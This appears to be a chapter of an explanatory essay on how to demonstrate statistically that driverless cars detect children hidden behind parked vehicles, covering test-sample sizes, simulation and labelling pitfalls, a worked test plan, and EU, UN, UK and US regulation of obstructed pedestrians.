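Suppose a car fails in a share p of its encounters with hidden pedestrians, and each encounter is independent of the others. The chance of n encounters in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually rule out any value of p that would produce such a clean record less than 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives

p ≈ 3 / n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is the rule of three, and 3/n is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. Showing that a car fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 encounters therefore takes about 3,000 clean ones. For 1 in 100,000, it takes about 300,000.

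A single failure raises the 3 in the formula to 4.74, and a second raises it to 6.30.

| Failures | Upper bound after 3,000 encounters | Encounters needed to show a rate below 1 in 1,000 | Encounters needed to show a rate below 1 in 200 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 600 |
| 1 | 1 in 630 | 4,740 | 950 |
| 2 | 1 in 480 | 6,300 | 1,260 |
| 3 | 1 in 390 | 7,750 | 1,550 |

A test that allows no failures can easily reject a good car. If the limit is 1 failure in 1,000 encounters, a car with a true failure rate of 1 in 2,000 has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 encounters without a failure. A longer test that tolerates a few failures is less likely to reject such a car.

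### RAND's mileage figures ten years later

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), applied this reasoning to miles. Americans suffered 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so a fleet would need 275 million miles without a death to show that its rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years. To find the distance needed to show that a fleet is safer than human drivers, they used

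n = r × [(1.645 + 0.842) / (h − r)]²

where h is the human rate per mile and r is the fleet's. The two constants correspond to 95% confidence and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. If the fleet's death rate is 20% lower, the answer is about 11 billion miles, or roughly 500 years for the same hundred cars. Injuries are more common, so the equivalent distance for reported injuries is 161 million miles.

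Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release. At the time, Google's fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles. Waymo, which grew out of that project, had reached 271.3 million driverless miles by the end of June 2026. At more than 4 million miles a week, it would have passed 275 million in July, but that distance is enough only for a fleet with no deaths. Reaching 11 billion miles at the same pace would take more than 50 years. The fleet is well past RAND's 161 million miles for injuries, and its injury reduction is much larger than 20%, which makes it easier to demonstrate.

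### Why hidden children need more miles

By the same formula, to demonstrate a 20% reduction, the fleet must drive far enough that human drivers would have had about 124 crashes of the relevant kind. By Waymo's benchmark, human drivers would have had 93 pedestrian injury crashes over the miles its fleet had driven to June. At that rate, 124 crashes would take about 360 million miles, which the fleet should reach around the end of 2026.

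In the British police figures for 2013, children hidden by a stationary vehicle were 7% of pedestrian casualties. If the same share applied to Waymo's benchmark, human drivers would have had about 7 such crashes. Reaching 124 such crashes would take 5 billion miles, or about 24 years at the current pace.

Even a record with no such crashes would leave a lot of doubt, because the upper bound would still be 3, a little under half the human figure. With three crashes the bound would be 7.75, so the data could not rule out that the fleet was worse than human drivers. The 7% figure comes from police opinion in another country. It also includes children who were only slightly hidden, so the number of crashes with heavily occluded children is probably smaller still.

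### Near misses in fleet logs

Near misses are much more common than crashes, but we have to convert them into a crash rate. Extreme value theory does this by fitting a curve to the most dangerous events and extending it to a collision. Suppose a fleet's cars came within 1.5 seconds of hitting a pedestrian 1,000 times in a year, within 1 second 100 times and within half a second 10 times. If the pattern continued, we would expect about one collision. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) describes how Anis and colleagues applied such methods to driverless-car data from San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles.

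The method assumes that collisions are more extreme versions of near misses. Undetected pedestrians can make that assumption false. In an ordinary near miss, the car detects someone late and brakes hard. If the car never detects a child, it doesn't brake at all, and a curve fitted to cases of late braking may badly underestimate how often this happens. If the log contains only what the detector reported, a near miss with an undetected child may not appear in it.

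*Counterfactual Closing-Acceleration Risk* (2026) notes that dangerous situations that never become conflicts are also left out. For example, a car might pass a gap between parked vans much too fast when nobody happens to step out.

Searching the logs for difficult scenes produces an unrepresentative sample. Hüger warns that the high share of failures in his risk-selected images is a biased measure of performance. To recover a rate, an analyst must know how likely each encounter was to enter the sample. If the search keeps every encounter beside a van but only one in 100 elsewhere, each encounter kept from elsewhere must count 100 times.

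### Checking simulation on a test track

Developers can also stage encounters with a dummy or simulate them. Fremont, Kim and colleagues did both for one manoeuvre in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020). A car running Apollo, an open-source driving system, turned right while a pedestrian crossed the road, paused and walked on. The researchers simulated 1,294 versions and counted a version as unsafe if the pedestrian came within 2.5 metres of the car's centre, which happened in 2% of them. They then chose seven versions and tested them in 23 runs on a Californian test track, using a real car and a moving dummy.

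| Result in simulation | Track runs | Unsafe on the track |
|---|---:|---:|
| Unsafe (2 versions) | 8 | 5 |
| Safe (5 versions) | 15 | 1 |

The unsafe runs included one collision. When the researchers replayed the data, they found that the software had failed to detect the dummy for at least a second. They attributed four of the other five unsafe runs to planning and one to a wrong prediction of the pedestrian's movements. The results support using simulation to choose track tests, but they include only one perception failure, and the pedestrian in the scenario did not emerge from behind a parked vehicle. One unsafe run in 15 is compatible with a true rate as high as 28%. In one version of the scenario that was safe in simulation, the car's closest distance to the dummy on the track varied from 3 to 14 metres between runs.

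Setting up the track took about eight people half a day, and about 25 runs took the other half. At 25 runs a day, 3,000 runs would take 120 working days. Those runs would be evidence about real streets only if the dummy looked like a child to every sensor and the staged encounters varied as real ones do, since repeating one arrangement would mainly test that arrangement.

### Whether simulated images fool a detector in the same way

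Simulation can supply millions of encounters, but adding more doesn't correct errors in the simulator. Suppose a simulator draws the top of a child's head too clearly, so the detector finds her in 99.9% of runs when the true figure is 98%. More runs would only estimate the wrong figure more precisely. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, call this false confidence and distinguish it from false alarms, which are simulated failures that don't occur in reality. Of the 235 studies they reviewed, 94% reported checking or measuring the gap between simulation and reality in some way, but only 61 studies used more than one family of measures, such as the detector's output together with the car's behaviour.

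*Making the Discrete Continuous* (2026) darkened images of real pedestrians in better light to match images of real pedestrians in dark scenes, then ran a detector on both sets. With a realistic model of camera noise, the detector's scores on the two sets were mostly too close to tell apart, though one stricter score still differed. *NeuroNCAP* (2024) compared recorded street images with computer-rendered versions of the same scenes. One driving model detected objects almost equally well in both, while another's score differed by about 3 points. A developer therefore has to repeat this comparison with its own detector.

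A simulator can also leave out the objects that confuse a detector. *Fixing the Twin, Not the Detector* (2026) trained a roadside lidar detector on a digital copy of a street. On real data, two-thirds of the detector's confident pedestrian detections were street clutter that the copy did not contain.

*Querying Labelled Data with Scenario Programs for Sim-to-Real Validation* (Kim, Shenoy and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to check whether a detector's failure in simulation also occurs on real images. Given a formal description of the simulated scene, the software finds real images whose labels match it, and a developer can then run the detector on them. The researchers tested the search on 700 street images. For a pedestrian at an intersection, it found 58 matches, but 8 were wrong because the labels put the pedestrian in the wrong place. For a car cutting in, it found none, so a developer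 would have to record new data. The researchers had removed images with more than four objects, partly because people comparing the images by eye might have missed occluded ones, so the method still needs testing on crowded scenes, where hidden pedestrians are common.

### Replaying human crashes

Reconstructed crashes have the advantage of being based on real events. In *Waymo simulated driving behavior in reconstructed fatal crashes*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues reconstructed 72 fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced the people involved with Waymo's software, one at a time. The software avoided the collision in all 52 simulations where it replaced the road user who started the conflict. In the 39 where it replaced the one responding, it avoided 82% of the collisions and made another 10% less severe.

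By the rule of three, 52 results without a failure put the upper bound on the failure rate at about 6%, even if we treat the results as independent and the simulation as exact. Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge that it is difficult to reconstruct a single crash from a police report alone. When a van hides a child, an error of half a metre in the van's position may change the result. Records of human crashes also leave out encounters that people handled safely. If people usually notice a child's head above a bonnet and a detector doesn't, those records will include few of the cases the detector misses.

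### Thirty images of one child

A camera that takes ten images a second records a child 30 times in three seconds. If a detector finds 100 children in all 30 of their images, the upper bound on the share of children it misses is about 3%, because the test included only 100 children. Counting the 3,000 images as separate successes would wrongly suggest a miss rate below 1 in 1,000.

Counting images can also overstate failures. The collision on the test track was one failure, but at ten images a second, one second without a detection means about ten missed images. The tester should decide in advance what counts as an encounter and then score each encounter once. Encounters with several children leaving the same school on the same morning may not be independent, because the light, parked cars and angle of view may be the same. *Fixing the Twin, Not the Detector* similarly warns that good results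 on test images recorded close together in time show how a detector performs in that recording rather than in other places.

### Pedestrians missing from the labels

If the people who labelled the test images missed a child, the test doesn't count the detector's failure to find that child. Suppose 1,000 hidden pedestrians are present and the labels include 800 of them. If the detector misses 240 of those 800, its measured miss rate is 30%. If it also misses 160 of the 200 unlabelled pedestrians, its true miss rate is 40%. The test counts the 40 unlabelled pedestrians it does find as false alarms.

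In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) organised a large relabelling of well-known image collections. Several people marked every possible object, and at least 11 people then judged what each one was. Reviewers found that the original labels had missed 11.1% of visible objects in Cityscapes, the source of CityPersons' images, and 41.5% in KITTI. The KITTI figure includes objects in areas the original labellers deliberately ignored, and both figures cover vehicles as well as people. The missing objects were mostly small, occluded or tightly packed. The new labels still missed 3.8% in Cityscapes and 11.6% in KITTI.

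*From Label Error Detection to Correction* (2025) found 228 unlabeled pedestrians in part of KITTI. Its estimate ranged from 42 to 683, depending on how small or uncertain a pedestrian could be and still be counted. *Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions* (2022) also found label errors in 32 of 46 driving scenes published by the ride-hailing company Lyft.

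Missing labels limit what a clean test record can prove. If the labels leave out 1% of hidden children and the detector misses the same ones, it can pass every scored encounter and still miss 1% of them. More encounters won't reveal the problem without an independent way to find the children, such as a roadside camera or a staged test in which the dummy's position is known.

### Evidence from last year's software

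Suppose a company has 600 clean encounters, 150 from each of four software versions. Together they suggest a failure rate below 1 in 200, but the current version's 150 suggest only a rate below 1 in 50. Combining the versions assumes that no update made the detector worse with hidden pedestrians, which the company still needs to establish. Kalra and Paddock expected that verifying changes in performance through road driving would take "many millions of miles".

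Replaying old recordings through the new software is a good first check because it costs little and reveals any child whom the old version found and the new one misses. But the recorded images stay the same even if the new version would drive differently. If it keeps half a metre further from parked cars, its cameras will capture different views from those in the recording. A set of recordings also becomes a less reliable test with repeated use. The developers of the roadside lidar detector tried many versions on the same images and found that the gains were larger on those images than on new ones. A company should therefore reserve some encounters for the final check.

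### A worked plan for one limit

The plan below is for a company that wants to show that a new detector is rarely too late in detecting heavily occluded children. Apart from the fleet's weekly mileage, the figures for exposure and performance are invented.

An encounter counts when a child steps out within two metres of the car's path and a parked vehicle hid at least 80% of her when she first came into view. The detector fails if it has not stably detected her by the last moment when hard braking would stop the car before it reached her. If she appears too late for even a perfect detector to help, the company reports the encounter separately as evidence about speed. The detector may fail in at most one in 100 encounters. Half of that allowance covers failures in encounters the company finds in its logs, and the other half covers failures in those it overlooks.

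Separate search software finds encounters by looking for children standing in the open near parked vehicles, then working back through the earlier images. People check every result without seeing the new detector's output. In 500,000 randomly chosen miles they find 10 encounters, or 20 per million miles, with a 95% interval of about 10 to 37. At that rate, a fleet driving 4 million miles a week would have about 80 encounters a week, with an interval of 38 to 147.

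The company also needs to know what fraction of children the search overlooks. It stages 600 varied encounters with child dummies, which takes about five weeks at the pace of the track tests described above. If the search finds the dummy every time, and dummies are no easier to find than children, it overlooks fewer than 1 in 200 children.

The company could test the detector on 1,550 encounters and allow up to three failures. A detector that fails once in 1,000 encounters would pass this test 93% of the time. It would pass only 55% of the time if the company instead required 600 encounters without a failure, although that test would take less than eight weeks. The longer test takes about 19 weeks, during which the new detector runs in the background while the released version drives. Each child counts once, and children who step out together count as one encounter. No single street may supply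 more than 2% of the encounters.

The detector fails the test at its fourth late detection and passes only after completing all 1,550 encounters, even if the early results look good. If it fails, the company repairs it and starts again with new encounters. The company also publishes the failed attempt, because a detector exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing one test but a 23% chance of passing at least one of five. If both the detector test and the staged search succeed, the company can claim a total rate below 1 in 100 with at least 90% confidence, rather than 95%, because either result could be wrong.

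After release, the company counts late detections in each half-year, which should contain about 2,080 encounters. Six or more late detections trigger an investigation. If the rate is still 1 in 1,000, the chance of a false alarm in any half-year is 2%. If it has risen to 1 in 200, the chance of an investigation is 95%. Any collision with a child triggers an investigation regardless of the count.

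After each update that could affect detection, the company replays the stored encounters and starts a new count. If updates arrive every eight weeks, each version will encounter about 640 hidden children. That is barely enough for a clean test at 1 in 200 and far too few for the longer test, so the company would have to update the detector less often or test each new version in the background for longer.

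## What laws and vehicle tests require for hidden pedestrians

The limit in that plan, one late detection in 100 encounters, was made up. Actual rules contain few numbers for hidden pedestrians, and most of those concern how much a car must slow down, not how often its detector may miss someone. Where the rules give no number, regulators ask the manufacturer to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable, and an official judges the argument.

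### The European Union's two duties

The European Commission's Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 sets the conditions for approving fully automated vehicles. A car travelling at up to 60 km/h must avoid hitting an "unobstructed" pedestrian who crosses in front of it at up to 5 km/h. If the pedestrian is obstructed, the car does not have to avoid the collision, but it must slow by at least 20 km/h before impact.

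The table shows what a reduction of exactly 20 km/h would leave. The risks come from the child injury curve by Haus and Gabler.

| Approach speed | Impact speed | Child's risk of serious injury |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 30 km/h | 10 km/h | 3% |
| 40 km/h | 20 km/h | 9% |
| 50 km/h | 30 km/h | 22% |
| 60 km/h | 40 km/h | 45% |

All four cars comply, so the duty gives a manufacturer no reason to make its cars approach parked vans more slowly. A faster car can even comply where a slower one would not. Waymo's car in Santa Monica slowed from about 27 km/h to just under 10 before it hit the girl, a reduction of some 18 km/h, which would have fallen short on a literal reading. A car that approached at 60 km/h and hit her at 40 would have passed because it slowed by 20 km/h.

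The duty also sets no minimum time that the pedestrian must be in view. With a delay of 0.3 seconds and hard braking, a car needs about one second to slow by 20 km/h. A child who walks out from two metres beside the car's path is in view for slightly longer than that before reaching it. A child who runs is in view for half a second, which is enough time to slow by only 6 km/h. Read strictly, the regulation would then require the car to have slowed down before the child appeared, but it doesn't specify whether slowing in advance counts towards the 20 km/h. As guidance, it suggests test scenarios from Euro NCAP, the European car safety rating programme, in which the child walks rather than runs.

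A separate formula covers road users who cut into the car's lane. At 50 km/h, most cars must avoid a collision if they have at least 1.41 seconds before impact, but only if the road user was visible for at least 0.72 seconds before entering the lane. The first sentence of the rule includes pedestrians who may start to cross, but a later sentence limits the formula to road users cutting in. If the formula does cover the running child, the car would not have to avoid hitting her, because she was visible for too short a time.

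The 5 km/h limit is disputed. The European Transport Safety Council and organisations for cyclists and pedestrians objected to the draft in the *Letter on Using Realistic Pedestrian and Cyclist Velocities*. They called it a logical error to base the maximum on the average speed, because half the population walks faster than that, and suggested using the 95th percentile instead. Measurements by Petersson and colleagues support their objection. At a crossing in Stockholm, 90% of pedestrians walked at 4.5 to 6.5 km/h, and in reconstructed German crashes the average was about 7 km/h.

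Manufacturers may depart from any of these figures if they document their own assumptions, support them with data from cars in service and show that the vehicle is free of unreasonable risk. They must also set a criterion for the risk that remains. The Commission suggests an indicative figure of one death per 10 million hours of operation, which covers all crashes and does not separate the deaths of hidden pedestrians from those of passengers. By the rule of three, showing that rate on the road would take 30 million hours without a death. A fleet of 1,500 cars driving twelve hours a day would need about four and a half years to reach that total, so a manufacturer seeking approval has to use simulation and tests to argue that its vehicle meets the figure.

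The regulation requires the car to record certain events, including any collision it detects and the start of any emergency operation. A car that narrowly misses a child it never detected would not start an emergency operation, so it might not record the near miss.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (March 2026) left the pedestrian duties unchanged but added a much stricter one for automated valet parking, in which a car drives itself to a parking space at no more than 30 km/h. The car must avoid all collisions with anyone crossing its path, and the approval tests include obstructed moving objects. Several other tests use the "smallest relevant object", which the manufacturer specifies and the amendment defines as the smallest vulnerable road user the system can detect. If a system can't detect a toddler, these tests would use a larger object and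 wouldn't reveal the problem, even though the car would still be required to avoid hitting a toddler.

The same amendment removed a cap of 1,500 registrations a year per vehicle type, but only for valet parking. Driverless taxis are still subject to the cap and the weaker duty.

UN Regulation 157, an older rule on automated lane keeping, offers little guidance on hidden pedestrians. The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) wrote it for roads that prohibit pedestrians and cyclists. It requires the car to avoid a pedestrian who crosses anyway, but again only one who is unobstructed and moving at no more than 5 km/h.

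### A child dummy behind parked cars

Two testing programmes include a hidden child. FMVSS 127, a US safety standard for automatic emergency braking, was issued by NHTSA in 2024. Euro NCAP runs the other programme, which gives star ratings to new cars but cannot ban them from the road. Both use a child-sized dummy that emerges from behind parked vehicles on the side nearest the kerb.

| | FMVSS 127, as issued | Euro NCAP |
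|---|---|---|
| Speed of the car | up to 50 km/h | up to 60 km/h |
| Speed of the child | 5 km/h | 5 km/h |
| Result required | no contact | none, but a better result earns more points |
| Force | legal requirement, from September 2029 | voluntary rating |

FMVSS 127 is stricter than the European regulation on this point, because a car that hits the dummy at any speed fails. Under Euro NCAP's scoring before 2026, a car approaching at more than 40 km/h could earn full points by slowing by 20 km/h, which may be where the European regulation's figure comes from.

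A car can meet the American requirement because the dummy moves slowly. If the parked cars are one metre to the side of the test car and the dummy heads for the middle of its bonnet, the dummy is in view for about 1.9 metres, which takes 1.4 seconds at 5 km/h. A car at 50 km/h travels 19 metres in that time and needs 16 metres to stop. A child running at 3.94 m/s would cover those 1.9 metres in half a second, and the car would hit the child at about 45 km/h, with a nearly 60% risk of serious injury. Passing the test therefore doesn't show that a car would protect a running child.

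Petersson and colleagues, whose work contributed to Euro NCAP's 2026 update, examined 140 crossing crashes in detail and found a blocked view in 67 of them. Moving or briefly stopped vehicles blocked the view in 32 cases, and parked vehicles did in 12. The existing test doesn't cover vehicles on the opposite side of the road or pedestrians who appear between them, as the girl in Santa Monica did. In the larger German sample, almost two-fifths of the pedestrians hidden by an obstruction came from the left, the far side for a car driving on the right. The 140 cases were not a random sample, but the German figure suggests that the test omits a large share of these crashes.

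Test tracks are also emptier than the real scenes, nearly all of which contained posts, usually several. Other people stood within seven metres of the victim in about a fifth of the crashes recorded by Volvo's cars. Petersson and colleagues cite tests in which emergency braking performed worse as the surroundings became more realistic. Euro NCAP began to add such variations in 2026, but it makes only one change to an existing scenario at a time. Its next revision is due in 2029.

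A few successful runs show little about a car's reliability, even in the exact arrangement tested. Ten successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%. Staged tests are better at exposing a car that cannot do the manoeuvre at all, so a regulator could reasonably require a driverless car to pass one before release.

### The UN regulation adopted in June 2026

UNECE's vehicle forum adopted UN Regulation 185 in June 2026, together with a parallel Global Technical Regulation, No. 26. According to UN News (2026), Regulation 185's requirements include an audited system for managing safety, credible test methods, evidence that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk, and monitoring after release. The car must drive at least as well as a competent human.

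A co-chair of the drafting group explained that the regulations rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, safety case and in-service reporting than on strict pass-fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a collection of official session reports. This approach makes sense for a rule that has to cover buses, lorries and robotaxis on many kinds of road, but it means that protection for hidden pedestrians depends on what the manufacturer puts in its safety case and how closely the approval authority examines it.

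The regulation isn't yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries on 30 July, and they have six months to object. It takes effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than one-fifth of them object. The parallel regulation exists mainly for countries outside that approval system, including the United States. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each country is expected to start incorporating all or part of it into national law, but may decline if it gives the forum its reasons.

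Much depends on the meaning of "competent and careful human driver". The draft guidance treats the phrase as a general concept and requires the manufacturer to explain how it determines and applies the standard. A proposal summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes two broad methods and treats neither as better by default. A manufacturer can compare its car with a reference driver, or assess whether the car behaves as a careful driver would.

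Those methods can give opposite results for a hidden child. Waymo's car in Santa Monica passes a comparison with the company's simulated attentive driver, but an examiner assessing behaviour might fail it for its speed before the girl appeared. Waymo and Koopman disagree on this point, and the draft guidance lets each manufacturer choose between the methods, subject to the approval authority's agreement.

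The Dutch approval authority, RDW, is considering a demanding behavioural standard for automated lane keeping. According to the British consultation paper *Automated vehicles*, it would define the careful and competent driver as someone skilled enough to start training as a driving examiner. Examiners already notice whether a learner slows for parked vans that could hide a child, even when no child is there.

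A November version of the guidance covers normal driving, critical situations, failures, safety cases and monitoring, according to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs (2026). The summary does not mention blocked views. A manufacturer would presumably have to treat a child emerging from behind a van as a critical situation, and could treat the approach to the van as normal driving. The manufacturer would then need to show that the car drives carefully in both. A safety case that covered only the emergency could leave out how fast the car approached the van.

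The assessment rules appear to need more work. In a paper dated 30 September, the United Kingdom pointed out inconsistencies in Regulation 185, including requirements with no specific provision for assessing them (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). Countries may vote on the guidance in March 2027, after the regulation is due to take effect.

Monitoring after release could fill some of the gap. The European Commission has tested two possible indicators, following distance and time to collision, on American recordings of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Both distinguished crashes from normal driving fairly well. Following distance scored 0.88 and time to collision 0.83, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. But neither would register a child the car never detected, so an authority would also have to require manufacturers to search their recordings for late detections.

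### Britain's draft principles

British ministers will use a statement of safety principles to decide whether a driverless car is safe enough. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the principles must aim to ensure that the cars are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and that roads are safer with them than without them. The government published a draft of ten principles for consultation in June 2026.

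Three of the principles apply directly to hidden pedestrians. One requires cars to "predict, detect and respond to hazards proactively", including potential hazards. A child who may be standing behind a van is a potential hazard, so this principle covers the car's speed before anybody appears. The European duty on obstructed pedestrians doesn't clearly cover that. Another principle is to show particular consideration around people at greater risk, including children.

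Under the third, manufacturers should avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". This appears to permit an increase if it is proportionate. Elsewhere in the consultation, the government writes that better safety overall shouldn't come at the expense of any group, which would rule out any increase. In the invented city, injuries to hidden pedestrians rose by a fifth while the total fell by two-thirds, and an official could call that proportionate. The official could also decide, as under the European expert group's recommendation, that hidden pedestrians are not a group.

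The government considered a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, but rejected it for several reasons. British trials are too small to produce statistically significant results in the near future. Human crash rates differ between types of road, and some police forces have had trouble recording collisions reliably. Collision figures also arrive too late for a minister who must decide before the cars are released.

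These reasons are sound for collision rates. They would also apply to the test plan described earlier, because at 20 encounters per million miles, 1,550 encounters with hidden children would take nearly 78 million miles. But these reasons do not rule out a numerical requirement for staged encounters, which a company can run before it has a fleet. The government could keep its principles and still publish a speed at which a car must be able to stop for a child who steps out from behind a van.

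The Department for Transport commissioned six workshops in three places on public views of the careful and competent standard. Participants moderately supported the standard, and support grew when they understood that it is higher than that of the average driver. Many found the phrase "careful and competent" ambiguous. They usually described careful driving in terms of behaviour, such as anticipating hazards and choosing a suitable speed for the conditions, rather than statistics. One suggestion was to use the advanced driving exam as a benchmark. Six workshops can't measure national opinion, but the participants' idea of careful driving is close to Koopman's.

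Under another principle, the human data a company uses as a benchmark should come from comparable places and circumstances and represent unimpaired, undistracted British drivers who obey traffic rules. A company therefore could not defend its cars' speed past a British school by comparing it with the speed of all traffic in Phoenix. It would need measurements of how law-abiding drivers behave on similar streets, which are missing for Santa Monica.

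### American investigations after a crash

The United States has no national approval process for driverless cars. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, and NHTSA can investigate if it suspects a safety defect. Federal law defines vehicle safety as protecting the public from unreasonable risk of accidents, including risk from how a vehicle performs, so a detector that works as designed can still be part of a defect. If NHTSA finds a defect, it can order the manufacturer to recall the vehicles, which for a driverless fleet may mean a software update.

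In a 1975 case about truck wheels made for General Motors, a federal appeals court said that NHTSA must show a significant number of failures to prove a defect. What counts as significant depends on the failure rate, the rate for comparable parts and the part's importance to safe operation. This standard suits a rare but dangerous weakness better than a fixed statistical threshold would, because fewer failures may be enough when a part matters greatly to safety. But a pedestrian detector has no obvious "comparable part". NHTSA could compare it with other companies' detectors or with human eyesight, and that choice could decide a case.

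In practice, the agency has asked how the cars behaved. In 2023 it investigated whether Cruise's cars took appropriate caution around pedestrians in the roadway, and it is now investigating whether the car in the Santa Monica collision did so near a school at drop-off time. The agency can answer either question without calculating a miss rate, and a good overall record is not enough to settle them. Investigators can ask why a car was going at a particular speed on a particular street.

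However, the inquiry usually starts after somebody has been hit or nearly hit, and companies learn what caution was appropriate only when it ends. NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance, which may include chapters on safety cases and on how the cars should behave. Comments are open until the end of July 2027, so clearer expectations may not come soon.

### Which of the three views each regime follows

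Reducing injuries overall is not enough under any of these regimes. British law comes closest to that standard because safer roads are one of its two aims, but a minister would decide whether to authorise a car mainly by how it behaves. The British approach therefore judges the whole vehicle, and its principle on groups of road users partly reflects the argument for a separate limit.

Regulation 185 sets its standard for the vehicle as a whole. A manufacturer may still include a limit for hidden pedestrians in its safety case, and an approval authority could press for one. European Union rules also set a whole-vehicle standard, but they add a separate duty for obstructed pedestrians. That duty is a subgroup limit in form, though a weak one, because it allows a collision at 40 km/h.

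FMVSS 127 comes closest to setting a separate limit for hidden pedestrians, because a car that hits the hidden child fails however well it does in the other tests. Euro NCAP also tests the hidden child separately, but a car can make up the lost points elsewhere. Both use a staged manoeuvre, and neither limits how often a car may fail on real streets.

American defect investigations assess how the vehicle behaves, so they too are closest to the whole-vehicle view. But they can focus on one kind of encounter even when a company's average looks good, as the inquiry into Cruise did.
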